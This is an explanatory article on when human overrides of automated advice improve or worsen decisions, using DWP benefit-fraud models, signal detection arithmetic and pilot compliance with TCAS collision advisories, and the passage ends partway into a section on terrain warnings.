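# Human override of automated recommendations: from cockpit alerts to government decisions

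## What an advisory system is, and how to tell a good override from a bad one

An advisory system automatically gives a score, an alert, a recommendation or a draft to a person who makes the decision. Pilots, doctors, judges, social workers and benefit officers all use them. Some apply fixed rules, such as hospital prescribing software that checks for two drugs that should not be taken together. Others are statistical models trained on past cases. An override is a decision that departs from what the system recommended.

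Organisations keep a person in this position largely because they hope the person will catch the system's mistakes. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call this a central promise of having a human "in the loop", but note that people often cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and so follow bad advice and reject good advice. An override can therefore make a decision worse. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), the EU's own privacy watchdog, calls human oversight "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. The arithmetic for checking whether overrides have that effect is the same for a cockpit and a benefits office.

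### Where the human decision sits

A score estimates something, usually a risk, and leaves the action open. An alert signals a condition that needs attention or action. A recommendation names the action to take. A draft is the text of the decision, written by the system for the official to sign, edit or discard. These forms differ in how much work they leave to the official, and so in their default, meaning the outcome that takes effect if the official does nothing further, or that requires the least effort. An official given only a score still has to reach a decision, while one given a finished draft can approve it in a moment but has to write something to disagree.

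One system can give advice in more than one form. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies a child-protection tool that shows hotline staff a score from 1 to 20. The tool also labels some high-risk cases "mandatory screen-in", a recommendation that applies by default and that staff can set aside only with a supervisor's approval.

A more everyday case is Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, which lets claimants ask for an advance before their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, describes a machine-learning model that estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. A DWP employee reviews the available information on each request rated high risk and approves or declines it. The employee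 does not see the score or learn that the model sent the case. DWP also mixes in control cases, so that receiving a case is not in itself a sign of fraud.

Officials make their decisions after the model has applied its threshold, and they review almost exclusively the requests it flags. An official who approves a flagged request overrides the flag without knowing it was there. If the model passes a fraudulent request, no official will normally see it unless another fraud control picks it up or it falls into the random sample of low-risk requests that DWP sends for review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring, which is knowing what a system does and what could go wrong, and intervention, which is having the means to stop, override or modify it. The DWP employee has full power to intervene in a single case but, by design, can see almost nothing of how the model behaves.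 Others in the department monitor the model through statistics.

### Thresholds, false alarms and base rates

A threshold is the score or condition at which a system issues an alert or changes its recommendation. An imperfect system produces both false alarms (alerts when the condition it is meant to detect is absent) and misses (no alert when that condition is present), wherever the designers set the threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

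In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) built two versions of a traffic alert for student pilots, each with a different balance between misses and false alarms. Each version classified 80 aircraft, of which 46 were on a conflicting path and 34 were not. With a neutral threshold, the alert missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms. With a lower threshold, it missed 4 conflicts and gave 16 false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe note that designers usually choose the lower threshold because they assume a miss is worse than a false alarm.

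Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with the problem of picking out faint signals from noise, separates how well a detector discriminates from where its threshold lies. It starts from two rates. The hit rate H is the share of true cases that trigger an alert, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless cases that do. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

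d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a distance along a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Sensitivity, d′, is zero for a detector that cannot tell the two kinds of case apart and rises as the detector gets better at it. The criterion, c, falls below zero as the detector becomes more prone to sound. The two cockpit alerts have d′ values of about 1.3 and 1.4, so they discriminate almost equally well, but c is about −0.1 for the first and about −0.6 for the second.

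Neither number gives the pilot the probability that the current alert is true. That probability is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true, and it depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the condition is among all cases. More than half the aircraft in the experiment were real conflicts, so most alerts were true at either setting. Fraud, child abuse and mid-air collisions are much rarer among the cases a system screens.

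Take 1,000 cases of which 2% are true. The system catches 90% of the true ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No alert | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 alerts are true, a positive predictive value of 15.5%, although this detector is much better than either cockpit alert, with a d′ of about 2.6. Most of its alerts are false because harmless cases are so common. It flags a tenth of the 980 harmless cases, which gives 98 false alerts, and nine tenths of the 20 true cases, which gives 18 true ones. If 20% of the cases were true, the same system would give 180 true alerts and 80 false ones, and the predictive value would be 69%.

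*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) includes the textbook case of breast-cancer screening. In this example, 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 10% of women without cancer. Only about 7% of women who test positive once have cancer. Many people, including physicians, answer 80% when asked how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer. Psychologists call this error base rate neglect.

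Predictive values can also change between a trial and daily use. According to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), DWP justified a different model, which flags housing benefit claims for review, with a pilot in which two-thirds of flagged cases were receiving the wrong amount. The Guardian reported from official figures that, after three years of real use, two-thirds of flagged claims were legitimate. Either a lower base rate among ordinary claims than in the pilot or a model that was worse at telling correct from incorrect payments in new cases would be enough to produce this fall, but the cause cannot be determined from the published proportions alone.

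It is uncertain what share of the advances model's flags are correct. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model – Fairness Assessment* (2025) reports that officials confirmed fraud 2.9 times as often among high-risk requests as in a random control sample, but the share of correct flags also depends on how common fraud is. If 2% of the control sample were fraudulent, about 6% of flagged requests would be; if 20% were, 58% would be. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025), a letter to Parliament, Schofield, the department's most senior official, acknowledges that DWP has no formal random enquiry programme to measure the exact proportion of fraudulent requests.

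DWP counts a flag as correct if the official then refuses the payment, so every override is recorded as an error by the model, even when the official was wrong. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, but their referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct by this measure. DWP has said it will retrain the model.

### When a mostly false alert still deserves action

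Whether a predictive value of 15.5% justifies ignoring the system depends on how much harm each of the two errors does.

Let p be the probability that the condition is present, given the alert. Acting when it is absent costs C_FA, the cost of a false alarm, and failing to act when it is present costs C_M, the cost of a miss. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_FA and the expected cost of not acting is p × C_M. Acting is the cheaper choice when

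p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_FA, which rearranges to p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M).

If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the cut-off for acting on an alert is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. In the example, 15.5% of the alerts are true, so the official should act on them even though most are false. If each false alarm does 1 unit of harm, acting on all 116 alerts does 98 units of harm through needless actions, while ignoring them all does 162 units through 18 misses at 9 units each. If a miss did only four times as much harm as a false alarm, the cut-off would be 20% and the official should ignore the alerts. At the nine-to-one ratio, these alerts would stop being worth acting on if the base rate of true cases fell below about 1.2%.

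When the alert is the only information available, following the rule means responding the same way every time. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, call this extreme responding and contrast it with probability matching, in which people follow alerts about as often as they believe them to be true. An official who acted on a random 15.5% of the alerts in the example would incur about 152 units of cost, nearly as much as by ignoring them all.

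Officials can usually look beyond the alert, though, by opening the file, ringing the claimant or asking for a document. Manzey and colleagues treat such cross-checking as a time-consuming third option beside acting on the alert and ignoring it. After a check, one alert may look 60% likely to be true and another 1%, and the rule then applies to each case separately. "Acting" therefore has to mean something definite. Opening a review delays an honest claimant's money, by a median of one day for approved requests in the case of the advances model. Refusing the money harms that claimant far more, so the same flag can easily justify a review and still fall far short of justifying a refusal.

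The rule does not specify whose costs to count, which is often the main dispute in government. About one-third of the housing benefit flags were correct, so by the formula the reviews were worth doing only if a missed error cost more than twice as much as a needless review. The Guardian reported that DWP spent £4.4 million on officials' checks that saved no money. That figure excludes any costs to the households.

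### Following too much and following too little

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) distinguishes compliance, which is acting when an advisory system alerts, from reliance, which is trusting that all is well when it is silent. In the worked example, 15.5% of the 116 alerts are true and 99.8% of the 884 silent cases are harmless. An official could therefore sensibly double-check every alert and hardly ever check the silent cases.

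A lower threshold tends to push the two apart. Misses become rare, which supports reliance, while false alarms multiply and can lead to the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond more slowly or less often even to true alerts. The separation is not complete. In the experiment in *Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning*, participants' compliance was unaffected by how trustworthy the silence was, but their reliance did vary with how trustworthy the alerts were. (Research on AI advice often uses "reliance" more loosely, for following a system at all. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), for instance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.)

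Parasuraman and Riley (1997) set out the usual terms for how people treat automation. Use is when operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, so that people fail to monitor it or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms, which they trace to designers who set the balance between false alarms and misses without considering the base rate, so some of the blame for disuse lies with whoever chose the threshold.

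Automation bias is a form of misuse in which a person follows a system's output, or relies on its lack of an alert, despite available evidence that the system is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to notice or act on a problem because the system did not flag it. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong advice and disregards contrary information. A benefit officer would commit an error of omission by letting through one of the two missed cases when a forged document was in plain view in the file. Refusing any of the 98 wrongly flagged claimants, despite papers that cleared the claimant, would be an error of commission. An officer who acts on a false alert that nothing in the file contradicts has been unlucky but has not shown automation bias, and may well have followed the cost rule correctly.

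Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the rejection of a system's advice, especially after seeing it err, even where the system is more accurate than the person. This term too is narrow, and does not cover someone who ignores alerts that fall below the cost cut-off. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, points out that people in some studies prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human one. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the type of task makes a difference. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where there is a fact to be known, such as whether an engine is on fire. They have mostly discussed algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do, where even the best model will often be wrong.

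### Two officials with the same override rate

The override rate, the share of recommendations or alerts that people override, is the figure organisations most readily collect. A low or high rate does not reliably show whether people are rubber-stamping recommendations or exercising independent judgement.

Suppose a system makes yes-or-no recommendations in 1,000 cases and is right in 800 of them. Two officials each override 200 recommendations. The first picks them at random. The second has some sense of where the system goes wrong and is right in half of the overrides.

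| | First official | Second official |
|---|---|---|
| Followed, and the system was right | 640 | 700 |
| Followed, and the system was wrong | 160 | 100 |
| Overrode, and the system was right | 160 | 100 |
| Overrode, and the system was wrong | 40 | 100 |
| Right decisions in the end | 680 | 800 |

Both officials override 20% of the recommendations. The first is right 68% of the time, compared with 80% for the system alone. The second gets 800 decisions right, the same number as the system alone. At the same override rate, an official who overrode only the 200 wrong recommendations would get all 1,000 decisions right, while one who overrode only correct recommendations would get 600 right.

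The general rule follows from the bookkeeping that Schoeffer and colleagues set out. In a yes-or-no decision, overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer. This is a corrective override, and it adds one right decision. Overriding a right recommendation takes one away. Hence

right decisions in the end = right recommendations + corrective overrides − wrong overrides.

If all errors are equally serious and there are only two options, overriding helps only if more than half of the overrides are right. With three or more options, an official can also replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves the number of errors unchanged. Overriding then helps only if the overrides that correct an error outnumber those that introduce one.

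Signal detection theory also helps explain why the second official gains nothing despite some ability to tell good advice from bad. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats human oversight as the task of detecting faulty outputs. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. The first official accepts 80% of both correct and wrong recommendations, which gives a d′ of zero. The second accepts 87.5% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones, for a d′ of about 1.15, not far below that of the cockpit alerts. The second official's skill yields no gain because correct recommendations are four times as common as wrong ones, so rejecting 12.5% of the correct ones cancels the benefit of rejecting half the wrong ones. This is the same base-rate problem as before, with the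 official in place of the alarm. Meyer describes a fairly consistent finding that a person with an aid does no better than the better of the two alone.

A very high override rate does show that overrides are making decisions worse. Only 200 recommendations in the example are wrong, so at most 200 overrides can be corrective. If an official overrides more than 400, more than half of those overrides must be wrong, and the results must be worse than the system's alone. Schoeffer and colleagues show that, in general, nobody can improve on a system by overriding its recommendations at more than twice its error rate. For a system that is right 90% of the time, that limit is 20% of its recommendations. There is no equivalent lower limit, because an official who never overrides may not be paying attention or may have a system that is right.

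When one kind of error does more harm than the other, the break-even point for overrides shifts, just as the cut-off for alerts does. An override is worthwhile when the probability that the recommendation is wrong exceeds the harm of a wrong override divided by the combined harm of a wrong override and of following a wrong recommendation. If following a wrong recommendation does nine times as much harm as a wrong override, overriding is worthwhile above a 10% chance of error. Even the first official's overrides would then be worthwhile, since 20% of the recommendations are wrong. Because that official overrides at random, the benefit would be a reason to move the system's threshold rather than a sign of good judgment.

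Applying any of this requires knowing which overrides were right and what the official would have decided without the advice. When the official and the system agree, nobody can tell whether the official deferred or reached the same answer independently. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines how much a person follows a system using only the cases where the person's own judgement differs from the system's. Laboratory researchers identify those cases by asking for a first answer, showing the advice and asking again. Von Felten and colleagues use this method to sort the disagreements into four outcomes: the person was right and held firm, was right and gave way, was wrong and accepted the correction, or was wrong and refused it.

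Schoeffer and colleagues observe that most workplaces never record an official's initial answer, because the official sees the case and the advice together. DWP avoids part of this problem by hiding the score from its employees, so they cannot defer to it. Another approach is to plant test cases with known answers in ordinary work. Some of the planted recommendations need to be correct, because otherwise an official who overrides everything gets full marks. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* similarly argues that tests reward suspicion if they score only the errors people catch. It proposes placing true but surprising statements beside the errors and penalizing people who "correct" them.

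## Collision-avoidance advisories that pilots are required to follow

Airline pilots have the final say over their aircraft, but international rules leave them very little room to reject a resolution advisory from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II). The system tracks nearby aircraft and, if one is on course to come too close, instructs the pilots to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. They have to follow the instruction at once, even if an air traffic controller has just told them something different. Aircraft also transmit their advisories to the ground, so researchers can compare each one with what the crew did.

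US authorities required large aircraft to carry such a system after mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the current risk for large jets at about one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours, nearly a hundred times lower than in 1970. Air traffic control and training improved over the same years, so TCAS accounts for only part of the drop. In the modelling they cite, TCAS cuts the risk of collision about eightfold when one of the two aircraft carries it.

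### From a radio reply to an instruction

TCAS is a last layer of protection. Route design and controllers' instructions should keep aircraft apart long before it is needed, and it matters mostly in the final minute before a possible collision. It works independently of the controller, by sending radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft every five seconds, or every second when the threat is greater. Each reply carries the other aircraft's altitude, and the delay before it arrives gives the distance. TCAS gives only vertical instructions, partly because bearing is much harder to estimate and partly because airliners manoeuvre better vertically than horizontally.

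The software projects both flight paths forward in straight lines at constant speed to calculate how long the aircraft have until their closest approach and how far apart they will then be. If both figures fall below set thresholds, the software warns the crew. The lower-level warning is a traffic advisory, which helps the pilots find the other aircraft and prepare but suggests no manoeuvre. If the threat grows, the software issues a resolution advisory, with a spoken command such as "Climb, climb" and a marking on the instruments that shows which vertical speeds to fly or avoid.

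According to Katz and colleagues, TCAS projects a standard climb and a standard descent, and chooses whichever direction gives more vertical separation at the closest approach. It then selects the mildest instruction in that direction that still gives a minimum separation. In their example, the minimum is 400 feet and the better direction is down. The candidates are limiting the climb to 500 feet per minute, not climbing, descending at 1,500 feet per minute and descending at 2,500. If both aircraft carry TCAS, a data link between them coordinates the directions so that one crew goes up and the other down. The system reassesses the encounter every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse its instruction.

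These projections include the pilot. They allow five seconds for a reaction, followed by a vertical acceleration of 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, which changes the vertical speed by about 483 feet per minute every second. A crew in level flight who must climb at 1,500 feet per minute therefore needs 5 seconds to react and 3.1 seconds to reach that speed. If the advisory changes, the crew has only 2.5 seconds to react. A slower or gentler response can leave less separation than the system calculated, which is why IATA's *Assessment of pilot response to TCAS RA guidance material* calls an immediate and correct response essential. (IATA is the airlines' trade association, and RA is the industry's abbreviation for a resolution advisory.)

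### Überlingen and the rule of precedence

On 1 July 2002 a Russian passenger jet and a cargo aircraft were converging at the same altitude over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller told the passenger crew to descend. Moments later TCAS issued advisories for that crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The passenger crew kept following the controller's instruction while the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided, and all 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

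Either plan could have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it, but the crews followed different plans. *AIRHILT* (2025), a paper on a test system for detecting air traffic conflicts, cites the collision as the reason resolution advisories must always take precedence over a controller's clearance. TCAS also has more recent information because it reassesses the encounter every second, whereas the radar tracks used for the European compliance figures below updated every four seconds.

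The software could not always compensate when only one crew followed its advisory. *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), a safety study by EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organisation, describes a flaw in the version available from 1999. If two aircraft climbed or descended together and stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude, the system failed to reverse its instructions. This could happen when one crew obeyed a controller or relied on their own view of the traffic. The next version, 7.1, detects that one crew is not responding correctly and reverses the instruction to the other crew. It does this only if at least 10 seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least 4 seconds remain before the closest approach.

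Under the international rule, as EUROCONTROL describes it, pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately unless doing so would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft, and they must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching terrain take priority over the advisory. To avoid some other difficult cases, TCAS issues no instructions to descend when the aircraft is less than about 1,100 feet above the ground, and no resolution advisories at all below about 1,000 feet.

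Pilots must follow an advisory even when they can see another aircraft in clear weather. In the few seconds available, they have little chance of checking whether that aircraft triggered the advisory or where it is going. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss civil aviation office (BAZL), likewise requires pilots to comply immediately, even if the advisory contradicts air traffic control.

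The great majority of these advisories would end without a collision whatever the crew did. A strict duty to comply still makes sense because an unnecessary climb does very little harm compared with a collision. But a pilot who ignores an advisory will almost always avoid a collision anyway, and so has little chance to learn from experience that the decision was a bad one.

### How often crews comply

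The largest public measurement is in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a EUROCONTROL report now in edition 2.2. The report uses 12 months of radar recordings from the busy airspace of western and central Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours. In 1,084 encounters, at least one aircraft received a resolution advisory. The analysis covers 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds, since a shorter one may end before a pilot can act on it.

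About 65% of these advisories were instructions to level off. They typically arise when an aircraft climbs or descends quickly towards an assigned altitude 1,000 feet above or below another aircraft. The controller has separated the two correctly, but the collision-avoidance system projects their paths in a straight line and doesn't account for the crew's plan to level off.

Michalski and Drozdowski graded the responses in two ways. Method A follows industry guidance strictly and compares the aircraft's vertical speed 8 seconds after the advisory with the speed required. They added Method B after experts objected that some crews could not have met that test. Method B is based on how far a pilot could have changed the vertical speed in the time available, given a normal reaction and normal acceleration.

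| Response | Method A, 8 s | Method A, 12 s | Method B, 8 s | Method B, 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| No response | counted as too weak | counted as too weak | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |
| Advisories graded | 1,032 | 875 | 894 | 803 |

IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint reminder from the international federations of controllers and pilots, quoted the figure of 34% flown in the opposite direction and called the trend alarming. But 315 of those 348 responses were to level-off advisories, and Method A counts an aircraft as going the wrong way if it is still climbing when it should be level, even if the pilot is already slowing the climb. These aircraft were climbing or descending at more than 2,100 feet per minute on average. A pilot climbing at that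 rate who waited five seconds and then slowed the climb exactly as expected would still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute at the 8-second mark.

Method B starts from the vertical speed when the advisory sounded, gives the pilot 5 of the 8 seconds to react and credits the other 3 with normal acceleration. For an instruction to climb, in feet per minute,

required speed at 8 seconds = speed at the advisory + (3 × 483) − 300.

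The final 300 allows for error in the radar data. An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute has to reach −1,500 + 1,448 − 300, or about −350 feet per minute. Its crew can therefore count as following the instruction to climb while the aircraft is still descending slowly, since a normal response could not have achieved much more by then. If the calculated speed is stricter than the speed in the advisory, the advisory's speed applies instead. Under Method B, a response counts as opposite only if the pilot changed the vertical speed in the wrong direction, which happened in just 1 of the 759 level-off advisories.

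Even with these allowances, 45% of responses at 8 seconds did not count as "followed". Most of these were weak responses in the right direction. The timing also favours the crews somewhat. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) notes that radar can register an advisory up to three seconds late, so a response measured at 8 seconds may have come as many as 11 seconds after the advisory.

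Pilots complied least with the most demanding instructions. By Method B, they were following 30% of instructions to climb and 34% of instructions to descend at 8 seconds, compared with more than 60% of instructions to level off. Compliance was especially poor among crews in level flight. Of the 22 told to climb, 15 made no measurable response, and none of the 16 told to descend followed the advisory fully. Slow responses explain little of this. Of the 35 crews who had not responded to a climb advisory after 8 seconds, 22 still had an active advisory at 12 seconds, and 20 of those 22 had still not responded.

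The high compliance rate for level-off advisories also calls for some caution, because most of those crews were about to level off anyway. A pilot who carried on as planned could be counted as compliant. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common view among experts that pilots often delay their response until they reach the altitude the controller assigned. As with officials who agree with a score, we can't tell from the recording whether pilots followed the advisory or would have done the same without it.

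When the system strengthened or reversed its first instruction because the original manoeuvre was no longer enough, more than half of the crews failed to follow the new instruction or went the wrong way. There were only about 30 such cases. Airline crews complied more often than others, following 59% of advisories as measured by Method B, compared with 40% for business aircraft.

In a 14-day sample of about 122,000 airline flights, 0.6% flew for at least five minutes at higher altitudes with TCAS in a mode that gives only traffic advisories, so their crews had no resolution advisories to follow. Michalski and Drozdowski believe most of these crews had selected that mode by mistake.

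### Whether departures made flights less safe

Michalski and Drozdowski compared the vertical separation between aircraft at their closest approach according to how crews responded to the advisory. They kept only encounters with a single advisory in which the aircraft passed within 1,000 feet vertically and one nautical mile horizontally. By Method B, vertical separation averaged 625 feet when crews followed an instruction to climb and 297 feet when they did not respond. For instructions to descend, the averages were 393 feet and 250 feet. The one crew that moved the wrong way after an instruction to descend had a vertical separation of 69 feet.

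This pattern is what one would expect if the advisories work, but the 625-foot figure comes from only two encounters and the 393-foot figure from five. Level-off advisories showed no consistent pattern, and in one group the weak responses ended with more separation than the correct ones. The closest approach can come long after a level-off advisory, so the distance may have little to do with how the pilot responded. The report concludes that compliance brings safety benefits, but acknowledges that there were too few cases for statistical significance. It also acknowledges having no estimate of how close each pair of aircraft would have come without TCAS, which is needed to tell a good override from a bad one.

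Incident investigations show the harm more directly. EUROCONTROL's 2017 study reviewed 90 serious losses of separation between aircraft en route. Seven were in the most severe category, and in two of these a crew had not followed a resolution advisory. No other safeguard worked in either case, and the study attributes the avoidance of a collision to luck.

### Why pilots depart from advisories

Radar shows what an aircraft did but not why, so EUROCONTROL surveyed pilots online with IATA's support and received 3,800 responses from 90 countries. Of these pilots, 1,387 had experienced a resolution advisory in the previous five years. Among the 1,321 who answered further questions, 194 recalled at least one that they could not follow or had not followed precisely. EUROCONTROL estimated from their answers that crews do not follow about 11% of advisories.

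Only 131 pilots gave a reason, and 59 of them (45%) said they had seen the other aircraft or were avoiding it by eye. Another 20 said the advisory ended before they could respond, and 14 were close to the ground. Just five cited a conflicting instruction from a controller, as happened at Überlingen. EUROCONTROL's summary puts visual contact at more than 70%, but only after excluding 50 answers as possibly legitimate. Six of those 50 answers came from pilots who did not trust the system, which the rule does not accept as a reason in itself.

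Two incidents in the study show how a judgement that looks sensible can go wrong. One crew continued an approach with a light aircraft in view, and the light aircraft then turned and descended towards them. Another crew ignored an instruction to descend because the other aircraft was climbing from below, and flying down towards it seemed more dangerous. The crew was reacting to what the other aircraft was doing at that moment, while TCAS was projecting where both aircraft would be at their closest approach.

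The survey's pattern by altitude is consistent with pilots not following advisories because they can see the other aircraft. Of the advisories that pilots said they had not followed, 46% came below 3,000 feet, compared with 13% of those they had followed. The radar data fit this explanation less well. Above about 29,000 feet, where aircraft approach each other faster and pilots are less likely to see the traffic in time, Method A still counted only 4 of 28 climb advisories as followed. Michalski and Drozdowski take this as evidence against the belief that non-compliance is mainly a low-altitude problem.

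The gap between 11% in the survey and 45% in the radar data has several likely causes. A pilot who climbs a little late or gently will usually remember complying, but the radar analysis counts that response as weak. Survey respondents also had to admit breaking a rule and recall events up to five years old. The figures are much closer if the radar count includes only crews that made no response or moved the wrong way, which was 10% by Method B. This match is partly coincidental, because about a third of the departures that pilots reported in the survey were weak responses.

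Earlier estimates varied just as widely with the definition. IATA's keyword searches of incident databases found that pilots did not follow 4% of advisories worldwide and 1% in Europe, while the figure was about 35% in European data from 2011. An older study cited in *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) found that pilots partially complied in 64% of cases and moved in the opposite direction in 23%, although some of those crews may have been flying under visual rules.

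Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, tested airline pilots in a simulator with a working TCAS and a controller directing them through busy traffic into Dallas–Fort Worth. They urged the pilots to use their best judgement. On average, the pilots complied for 96.6% of the time an advisory was active, but they complied fully in only 68% of the runs. How good compliance looks therefore depends on whether it is measured by time or by complete encounters.

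Pritchett and Fleming also tried several remedies. Changes to the traffic display made no significant difference, but a training programme was effective. *Training pilots for collision avoidance within a realistic operating context* reports that after pilots trained with conflicting information from TCAS and the controller, their compliance in such conflicts rose. Many airlines' collision-avoidance training had gaps. In the EUROCONTROL survey, only about 30% of pilots had practised advisories that take an aircraft through the other's altitude, and none reported practising a reversal.

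The radar study still appears to be the latest public measurement of compliance. Newer figures mostly count advisories, not pilots' responses. BAZL reports a stable number in Switzerland from 2022 to 2024, and CANSO (2025), the trade body for air traffic control providers, reported a worldwide decline in December 2025. Airlines can grade their own crews far more precisely from flight recorders, but they typically do not share the results. IATA now recommends Method B for this grading and planned to add it in 2025 to a dashboard for airlines that pool their flight data.

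### Fewer advisories, and aircraft that fly them

The wording of advisories caused some non-compliance. Before version 7.1, the most common advisory was "adjust vertical speed", and some pilots increased their vertical speed when they should have reduced it. Version 7.1 replaced it with "Level off, level off", which names the manoeuvre. Pilots responded the wrong way to only one of 759 level-off advisories, which suggests that the new wording is clear, though nobody has applied Method B to the old wording.

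Airbus has tried to prevent the advisories that arise when two aircraft are due to level off 1,000 feet apart. Its TCAS Alert Prevention function, TCAP, acts after a traffic advisory if the autopilot is on or the flight director is showing the pilot what control movements to make. TCAP slows the climb or descent towards the selected altitude earlier than usual, so that a straight-line projection of the aircraft's path no longer predicts a conflict.

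A new collision-avoidance system, ACAS X, replaces the rules behind TCAS. Katz and colleagues explain that TCAS rests on many if-then rules, and that changing one can affect both collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict. The developers of ACAS X started with a statistical model of how encounters unfold. They assigned penalties to collisions, unnecessary alerts and disruptive instructions such as reversals, then had a computer work out in advance the action with the best expected result for each situation. The system stores these actions in a table on board the aircraft and looks them up as the encounter develops. The version for airliners uses the same set of vertical instructions as TCAS, so the pilots' task stays the same, with fewer needless interruptions if the design succeeds.

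Fewer needless advisories should give pilots less reason to doubt the rest, though the link between needless alerts and doubt is clearer for ground-proximity warnings. The radar data suggest that this will not be enough to ensure compliance. Crews complied least with instructions to climb or descend, even though level-off advisories are the ones that most often arise between correctly separated aircraft.

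The other engineering approach is to have the aircraft carry out the advisory. By 2017 Airbus offered this on all its models except the A340. If the autopilot is engaged, it flies the required vertical speed, usually with an extra 200 feet per minute so that the crew can more easily monitor the response. The aircraft then follows the advisory unless a pilot intervenes. If a pilot is flying by hand, the flight director shows the commands to follow. EUROCONTROL found no other cockpit measure that could limit the consequences once a crew had failed to respond correctly.

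In Pritchett and Fleming's simulator, a larger share of runs had full compliance when advisories were flown automatically. But the time spent in compliance fell greatly for one manoeuvre, the crossing climb, in which an aircraft has to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

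## Terrain and traffic alerts that are often false

A pilot who receives a resolution advisory has no time to check it. Many other aviation alerts are false, and pilots and controllers can sometimes check them against a map, a radar screen or the view outside. Researchers can use these alerts to test for the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms weaken responses to true ones.

### How an aircraft detects the ground

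A ground proximity warning system (GPWS) alerts pilots who are about to fly a working aircraft into the ground. The early versions, which US airlines began to carry in the 1970s, had no map. A radio altimeter measured the aircraft's height above the surface directly below, and the system calculated how fast that height was shrinking. If an aircraft is 1,500 feet above the surface and that height is shrinking by 3,000 feet per minute, the crew has 30 seconds before impact, whether the aircraft is descending or the ground is rising. The system also checked whether the landing gear and flaps were extended, because an aircraft close to the ground with them retracted is probably there by mistake.

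This method gave many nuisance alerts, which occur when the equipment works as designed but there is no danger. For a few seconds, an aircraft crossing a ridge at a safe height can close on the ground as quickly as one heading into a mountainside. The method also missed real dangers, because a steep slope ahead does not change the aircraft's height above the ground until the aircraft is almost over it. Misses also occurred because every normal landing involves descending to the ground, so designers had to make the system less sensitive once the crew had set the gear and flaps for landing.

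In 1995 an American Airlines crew flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, although the aircraft's ground proximity warning system was working normally, according to *Korean Airlines Flight 801, HL7468*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). That accident and one at Guam two years later led the FAA to require a terrain awareness and warning system on US airliners by March 2005. The system compares the aircraft's position and projected path with a stored database of terrain, so it can warn of a hill before the aircraft reaches it and need not sound as often over hills the aircraft will clear.

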